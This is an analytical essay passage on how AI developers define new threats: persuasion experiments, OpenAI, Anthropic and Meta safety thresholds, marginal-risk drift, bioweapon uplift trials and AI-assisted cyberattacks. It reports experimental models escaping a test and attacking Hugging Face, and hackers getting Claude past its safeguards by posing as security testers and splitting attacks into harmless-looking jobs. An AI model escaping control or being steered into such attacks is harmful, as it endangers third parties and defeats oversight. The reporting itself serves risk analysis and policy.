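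Speed is a difference of degree, and some of the gap between AI and human persuaders may come from the experiment's rules. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, though a campaign worker could. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, so a friend or a family doctor might have done better.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21. The canvassers' effect could be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6, so the model's threefold advantage is less certain than the 15-pence gap. People might also decide differently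 about sums larger than £1.

### Reaching an audience

Sceptics had identified getting people to listen as the bottleneck, and paid participants have already agreed to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders and the people being persuaded about £12 an hour each, so a 14-minute conversation cost roughly £2.80 for each side. An AI model removes most of the persuader's cost but none of the listener's. At that rate, paying a million people to listen would still cost £2.8 million.

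The effects also faded. When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, usually ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new gift after about four and a half months. A campaign that held one such AI conversation with 5 per cent of voters would move average opinion across the electorate by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points ten months later. Repeated conversations might do more, but the experiments did not test that.

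Some actors can get attention far more easily. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in an American election cycle, and a volunteer can answer only so many replies. A campaign that has people's numbers and gets some replies is limited by its shortage of persuaders, and a chatbot removes that limit. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI in this way. The companies that make chatbots are in an even better position, since hundreds of millions of people consult them every week, sometimes about politics, without anyone paying them to. A company could influence those people by deciding which positions its model will argue for, whereas in 2019 OpenAI worried mainly about what outsiders would do with its model.

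Existing defences would stop some of this. Platforms can verify accounts and block networks of fake ones, which makes it harder for an outsider to start the conversation. Labelling AI-generated messages looks less promising, because an earlier study found that labels did not make them less persuasive.

The warning about machine-made persuasion was wrong about GPT-2, but it has since become stronger, though it remains unproven. GPT-2 made articles cheaper to produce when they were already plentiful, and it couldn't have kept up a 14-minute argument about policy. Later models can, and they do it better than skilled people, who are scarce. The failed predictions of 2019, 2020 and 2023 are good evidence that cheap content alone changes little, but they are poor evidence about conversation because no machine was good at it yet. OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely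 as the output of such models grew more reliable and coherent. Nobody has yet shown that AI conversations changed the result of an election or any other large decision.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the rules under which it tests new models for severe dangers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI had revised its categories to cover risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

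The announcement doesn't say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. "Net new" is a likely candidate, given what Kapoor and Narayanan found about the deepfakes of 2024. So is the last criterion, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

The experiments that tested AI against debaters and canvassers began six months later, in October 2025. They show that AI persuasion can be measured, and weaken the case that it adds nothing new. The effects faded, which supports OpenAI on the last criterion where opinions are concerned. An election is harder to undo, because the winner stays in office even if voters later return to their earlier views.

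## How AI developers' safety rules define a new threat

The criteria that excluded persuasion are part of an attempt by AI companies to write down in advance what would count as a new danger. Writers on terrorism mostly argued about novelty after an attack and had no agreed standard for judging it. A developer that publishes its standard before building a model gives outsiders something to check, but the developer writes that standard and can change it.

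### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk is "plausible" if OpenAI can trace a causal path from AI to the harm, and "measurable" if tests of a model can closely track the potential for that harm. It is "severe" if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It is "net new" if the same kind of actor could not cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. It is "instantaneous or irremediable" if, once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it.

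OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, partly informed these criteria. Meta also defines "net new" by scale, actor and cost, which amounts to the substitution test with the actor and budget specified. Under this definition, an old weapon can count as a new threat. For example, a state laboratory could grow dangerous bacteria in 2021, but a lone graduate with basic training probably couldn't. A model that enabled the graduate to do so would create a net new risk even though the bacteria were familiar.

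The definition is too broad on its own. Almost any useful tool makes something cheaper, so almost any harm becomes new "for that cost". The call that cloned President Biden's voice would qualify, since a human impersonator would have charged more. The severity criterion excludes such cases, and OpenAI seems to rely on it when explaining why its framework no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because a would-be builder still needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply.

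### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each category it tracks. A High capability would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while a Critical one would create a real possibility of "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent".

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
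| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces new generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

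Biology best fits the wording about precedent, because an expert with such a model might create a biological agent that nobody has faced before. In cybersecurity, skilled teams had already found and exploited unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the Critical level differs mainly in needing no human involvement. The level for self-improvement is defined partly by the size of a speed-up, and a fivefold speed-up in one sense differs from a twofold one only in degree.

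A numerical threshold can still mark a change of kind if a defence fails at about that point. OpenAI justifies its threshold by saying that AI research might become too fast for its present oversight to identify and reduce new risks. It doesn't explain why this would happen at five times the 2024 pace rather than three or ten times.

The first version of the framework, from 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI dropped them because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objects that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. With only two levels, a model can become much more capable without its official rating changing, as long as it stays below the High threshold.

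### A Critical model before a revised rule

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development for a model rated Critical. In 2025 it committed to halting work on any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

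In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and discussed the safeguards this required, but it had not yet issued the revised framework it had promised two weeks earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That earlier announcement cited Astra and a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A threshold gives little protection if the developer misjudges whether a model has crossed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

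OpenAI has since described parts of a replacement. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this requirement. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by late November, so the phrase "qualitatively new threat vector" apparently still applies.

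In May 2026 OpenAI added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The legal rules cover much smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI reused much of its High and Critical wording for the upper tiers in biology and cybersecurity, but the framework's definition of risk does not require the danger to be net new. The framework also includes harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has not yet set any levels.

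### Marginal risk in decisions and law

A danger can be new compared with 2021 and still add little to what other companies' models already make possible, so developers also consider marginal risk. When OpenAI's reviewers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they take into account rival models with the same dangerous capabilities and those models' safeguards.

OpenAI used this reasoning in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. Its researchers first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. That version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, and in biology it did at most slightly better than other developers' open models. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of the comparison with other open models.

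California sets the baseline differently. Rishi Bommasani, who developed the procedure for assessing marginal risk with Kapoor, was a lead writer of the state's 2025 report on frontier AI, and California passed a law on the subject a few months later. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that is already public, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. Under this substitution test, a company can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions but not to another company's chatbot, so rivals can't move the baseline.

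Judging a model by its marginal risk makes sense for a single decision. If attackers can download an unguarded model that does the same harm, safeguards on another model will stop few of them and will hinder chemists and security researchers with legitimate requests. The reasoning is much less safe when many developers apply it repeatedly.

### The moving baseline

Suppose a developer approves any model that raises the risk of some disaster by no more than 5 per cent over the model before it. It then releases 14 models, each exactly 5 per cent riskier than the last. Every model passes, but the final risk is 1.05 to the power 14, or 1.98, times the original risk, an increase nobody decided to accept. If the yearly chance of the disaster began at 1 per cent, it is now almost 2 per cent.

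The developer can also stay within the limit by splitting a larger increase in risk across several releases. A model that raises the risk by 10 per cent would fail, but two releases that each raise it by slightly less than 5 per cent would pass. Several companies may be doing this at once, each including the others' latest models in its baseline. Meta's 2025 framework has a related weakness. It says Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if the company could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this rule would not cover a second model with the same ability, because that ability would no longer be unique.

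Marginal risk can also make a shared danger look like nobody's responsibility. If three companies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total chance is 87.5 per cent. With any one company removed, it would still be 75 per cent, so each can truthfully claim to add only 12.5 points. A Wisconsin court faced a similar problem in a 1927 case in which two fires had merged and destroyed a man's timber. The railway responsible for one fire had to pay, even though the other would have burned the timber anyway.

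### Ways to stop the drift

The simplest remedy is to measure every release from the same starting point. If the developer in the example had allowed a total increase of 10 per cent over its original model, it would have had to stop at the second release, which brings the total to 10.25 per cent. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to recognise dangers, both when it defines "net new" by reference to 2021 and when it compares novices with and without AI in biology. However, it lets rivals' models affect how strongly it guards against those dangers.

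A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time. Search engines now include AI-generated answers, so researchers have to work to limit a comparison group to the tools of 2021. With a fixed baseline, they also count harm that older models already make possible as part of each new model's risk. A developer may reasonably object to this, but the objection implies that the earlier releases were too dangerous.

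The rail industry has a stricter rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the equivalent system already in service. Repeated comparisons can't add up to a large increase in risk, because the rule doesn't allow even a small one. But railway engineers have accident records from similar trains, and AI developers often have nothing comparable. Their tests may also be too imprecise to detect a 5 per cent difference, in which case the risk could still double unnoticed over several releases. And because developers sell new models on their new abilities, they would have to add enough safeguards each time to offset any dangerous ones.

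European rules already contain a similar provision. OpenAI can skip an update to its safety report on a model if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The effect of this exemption depends largely on how often a company may choose a newer model as the point of comparison and how large a difference still counts as similar.

A limit on total risk would avoid the comparison between models. German railway engineers use a rule based on a yearly death rate of 2 in 10,000, which is their figure for older children, the age group least likely to die. A single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year, because other systems will add risk too. Applying this to AI would require dividing an allowance among competing companies and estimating the chance of disasters that have never happened.

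OpenAI has proposed shared limits that don't require such an estimate. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. All companies would then face the same thresholds, but perplexity measures general ability and only weakly tracks scores on individual tests, so it is a poor guide to particular dangers. The proposal would also let the limits rise as confidence in safety methods improves, so it would need some protection against the same drift.

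### When a rival goes first

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it used the clause, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the total risk and press the American government to regulate.

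OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This would stop two companies from undercutting each other in turn, because the one with weaker safeguards could not use the clause to weaken them further. But it lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk is a stronger check, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

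### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, caused by AI itself. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons instead concern the help a model gives to an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that AI had not caused such a doubling.

This test fixes beforehand how large the change in trend must be, which leaves less room to redefine success or failure later. AI must also cause the change, so a company that doubles its pace by buying more computers does not meet the test. Anthropic must therefore work out how much of any acceleration comes from AI.

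METR's investigation two months later shows how much depends on that step. It found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 70 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If the pace tripled, as METR thought possible, the same share would make it 2.4 times as fast, well above the threshold. METR's estimate therefore puts Anthropic close enough to the threshold that the answer could change with the method, but it doesn't prove the company wrong. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the matter.

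The two companies also set very different thresholds for how much AI must speed up research. If AI made research three times as fast for a year, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but, by that measure, not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024.

### Who judges

Most of the people who decide whether an OpenAI model poses a new threat work for OpenAI, which wants to release the model. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available.

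OpenAI sometimes puts the burden of proof on itself. It reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. Grotto and his colleagues had recommended the opposite presumption to NIST. OpenAI's approach, though voluntary, is better suited to a danger that might do great damage before anyone could prove it was new.

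Outside scrutiny increased in November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the four is tasked with deciding whether a model has reached High or Critical, but their findings could affect its safeguards.

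In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal limits what readers can judge, so readers should at least know where evidence is missing.

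Governments can check whether companies follow their own safety rules. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. On 16 November 2026, the state also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

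OpenAI called the same attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can fail to take ordinary care with an unfamiliar danger. California's nuisance law dates from 1872, and a ruling against OpenAI under it would suggest that existing courts can deal with some of the harm from such models, at least after it has happened.

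## Biological weapons: from known agents to novel ones

People who warn about AI and biological weapons make two claims. One is that AI will let more people make known weapons, such as the ones governments stockpiled in the twentieth century. The other is that AI will help people create weapons that have never existed.

If a biological weapon is already known, the only new threat AI could create is that more people could make it. Anyone who claims this has to show that a model helps an attacker more than a textbook or search engine would (the substitution test), and that most attackers fail for lack of that help (the bottleneck test). The precedent and response tests matter more for a novel weapon, because doctors may have no vaccine, drug or diagnostic test for a disease that nobody has seen.

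Novel weapons have some precedent. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists developed a new family of nerve agents, Novichok, and a secret Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people. AI would change the danger only if it let a much smaller organisation succeed at such work, or let a government get much further with it.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2).

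| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Known, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Novel, with potential for harm like that of COVID-19 or worse |
| Attacker | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and use it | Replaces a specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred |
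| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

CB-2 includes Anthropic's judgement that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. It also has a fixed baseline, like OpenAI's definition of "net new".

Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. But the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model can assist a team of experts long before it can replace the best of them.

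### Plans on paper

The early experiments tested whether a model helped people plan an attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) compared teams that had a language model and the internet with teams that had only the internet. No team produced a workable plan, and DailyAI reports that the plans made with a model were marginally less viable than the others. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

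OpenAI published a similar experiment in the same month, January 2024. It gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a set of planning questions, and let half of each group use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

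Both experiments were small. Walsh (2024) reported that RAND recruited 15 groups of three. He thought the two studies were more useful for designing better research than for settling the question. A forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, highlights RAND's warning that its method was sensitive to who was on each team. With so few teams, one unusually able biologist could shift the average.

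These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern models that METR later found could complete software tasks only a few minutes long. Turning a written plan into a weapon would also take much more work.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

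Of these people, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff taught everyone to work safely but gave no technical instruction, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. This counts against the idea that the models of 2025 turned beginners into virologists. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, because a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

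Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 14 could do it with a model, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26.

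So the models may have slightly reduced the number of successes, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it. The interval makes a tenfold increase very unlikely. But it applies only to single tasks in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. It also describes models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial.

Other results suggest that the models gave some help. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and this group succeeded at growing human cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

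Experts and experienced forecasters had expected far more participants to complete the central tasks, predicting 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group. They overestimated both how well beginners would do unaided and how much the models would help, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts of laboratory success based on a model's exam scores.

### From precaution to concern

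Developers had begun adding safeguards before the trial started. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind this decision. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July by treating its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. Neither company claimed to have shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model.

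In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users and the same model with stricter safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to everyone else. It wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had.

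The May revision changed the threshold from assisting teams of experts to replacing the world's best specialists. A model that materially helps a team of experts would seem to meet the old threshold but can fall short of the new one. Anthropic had some reason to make the change, since almost any good research tool helps experts. But the timing makes it harder for outsiders to treat the June result as a test against a standard fixed in advance.

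The evidence closest to CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a skilled AI user, worked on protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the teams did it in 16 hours.

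No team worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement. Three teams of each kind are also too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, so the model may well have narrowed the gap.

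Attack planning went less well. Anthropic asked five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, to use Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high help with most stages and the least help with acquiring and producing an agent, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that the model has CB-1 capabilities but does not reach CB-2. However, it also says that it is difficult to be fully confident about this, and that Anthropic has treated its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, as it did with Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic has adopted the safeguards that CB-1 calls for, but it has not demonstrated that someone with basic training can make a weapon with the model's help.

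Anthropic gives more specific reasons for its finding on CB-2. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also built on a user's poor plan instead of challenging it, made overly optimistic estimates and sometimes misrepresented published results. Experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4.

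These are judgements by small panels, and the panels disagree. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes how much Anthropic depends on evaluations that people have to run. The company's automated tests can show that a model is good at particular problems, but not whether it could replace a leading scientist over a whole project.

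### What still stops an attacker

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs hands-on skill, materials, and an organisation that can keep working without getting caught. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological programme is an example. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, the Australian security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro says that having a recipe is different from being able to carry it out. Experts quoted there also say that the equipment and materials would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

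Nearly everyone in the Cambridge trial failed even with a fully equipped laboratory, which seems to support this argument. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation. They and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some novices may therefore have failed because of bad instructions, regardless of their manual skill. Newer models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

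Suppose a novice gets the right advice 30 per cent of the time and can then carry it out 20 per cent of the time. They would succeed 6 per cent of the time, much like the people in the trial. If a better model gave the right advice 90 per cent of the time, the success rate would triple to 18 per cent. It couldn't rise above 20 per cent without better practical skill, which sceptics emphasise. The trial doesn't reveal the true figures, so it can't show how much a more accurate model would raise the success rate.

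A model might also improve practical skill by helping with troubleshooting. Unlike a textbook, it can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that AI could lower the practical barriers to obtaining a weapon, partly by making troubleshooting easier and cheaper. It also notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

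So far, there is little evidence that novices can troubleshoot successfully with a model's help. In the Cambridge trial, 60 per cent of the people with models uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Anthropic's testers found that people who knew enough to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into later steps. A beginner using a model that sounds confident but is unreliable may lose weeks to one bad suggestion.

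Practical skill may be a weaker barrier than sceptics think. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. Its organisers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the group without models managed it. Participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory, and a determined attacker could spend far longer.

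The bottleneck argument is therefore weaker on knowledge than it was in 2024, but still strong on materials and organisation. The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the laboratory trial with current models, which nobody appears to have published.

Trained scientists already have laboratories and know how to use them, so a model that saves them time or fills a gap in their knowledge can help at once. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, the security scholar Filippa Lentzos says that AI amplifies their expertise instead of removing the need for it. OpenAI's 2024 experiment provided tentative evidence of the same pattern, since the biologists gained more than the students.

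There are also signs of demand from trained users. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got around its restrictions after it refused their first requests. Digi24 points out that legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics, so these cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon.

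### Biological design tools

A chatbot learns mainly from text, so it is most useful for finding, explaining and combining what people have already written. Biological design tools are AI models that learn from data about genes, proteins or other molecules. They can propose molecules or genetic sequences that may never have existed, and predict how these would behave. These tools are relevant mainly to the claim about novel weapons.

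MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes a well-known demonstration in which scientists used a drug-discovery program to generate designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. They made none of the molecules. The article adds that many scientists think present safeguards are sufficient.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, used AI to compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses are harmless to people, and scientists hope to use similar ones against infections. The work passes the precedent test for designing a working virus, since nobody had composed a complete, functional genome with generative AI before. It doesn't show that the same tools could design a virus that causes disease in people, which is a much harder problem.

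Design tools can supply many more candidates than a scientist could think of, but someone still has to make and test them. For a novel weapon this may be the hardest part, because nobody has an earlier result to copy and the attacker can't openly test the weapon on people. A better tool could reduce the number of candidates worth testing, but it would have to predict effects in the body very well to make testing unnecessary.

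The line between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of RNA sequences with measurements of their performance, and asked it to predict how well other sequences would perform and to design better ones. In one of eight attempts, its predictions beat those of the best of 57 human participants, whom the testers had drawn from the top of the American job market in this field. Anthropic treats the test as an early warning because the ability it measures is necessary, but far from sufficient, for designing novel biological sequences.

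The Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model can design new viruses or toxins if it has detailed biological data. The perplexity limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed are based on text, so they would be little help in assessing a model trained on genomes.

### Blocking and deterring

Defenders can respond to attempts to make known weapons partly by strengthening existing controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists new U.S. rules on ordering synthetic DNA among recent measures against bioterrorism. AI companies can refuse dangerous requests, though this doesn't stop people from using models they download and run themselves. An amateur facing several such controls may fail at any of them.

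Well-funded experts are harder for these defences to stop. HLTH (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said its existing biological safeguards were no longer sufficient because such people might seek its models' help. The company began sending many biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to an older, weaker model. It justified its safeguards by saying that its strongest models could give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, which would mean the models pass the substitution test. It also admitted that the safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. Because this makes the models less useful to paying customers, the safeguards are harder to dismiss as publicity than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2.

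Filters offer less protection against governments. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model, would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis with a similar conclusion about weapons programmes in general. Defenders may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state.

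Deterrence is harder to apply to biological weapons than to nuclear ones. Brodie's strategy of deterring attacks by threatening retaliation depends on a country knowing who attacked it. An outbreak may spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack, and even then the evidence may not identify the attacker. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, warns that AI could help attackers design agents that investigators can't trace with existing methods, though it also expects AI to help investigators. If attackers learned to avoid identification, threats of retaliation would deter them much less, though more vaccines and faster detection would still limit the damage.

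## Cyberattack: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and materials as well as advice. A cyberattack consists almost entirely of software, so an AI model that can write and run programs can do much of the work itself. Researchers can also test this ability more directly, by letting a model attack real programs or a simulated company network. As a result, we have far more evidence about AI's use in cyberattacks than in biological weapons.

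### Thirty targets in 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

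The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

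Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If so, and if the hackers were limited by their own time, they could run five to ten times as many attacks as before.

Attacks have run without an operator since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Unlike a worm, which repeats the methods its author gave it, Claude adapted to what it found on each network. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers already use. By the substitution test, Claude mainly saved labour, and a state could have got much the same result by employing more hackers.

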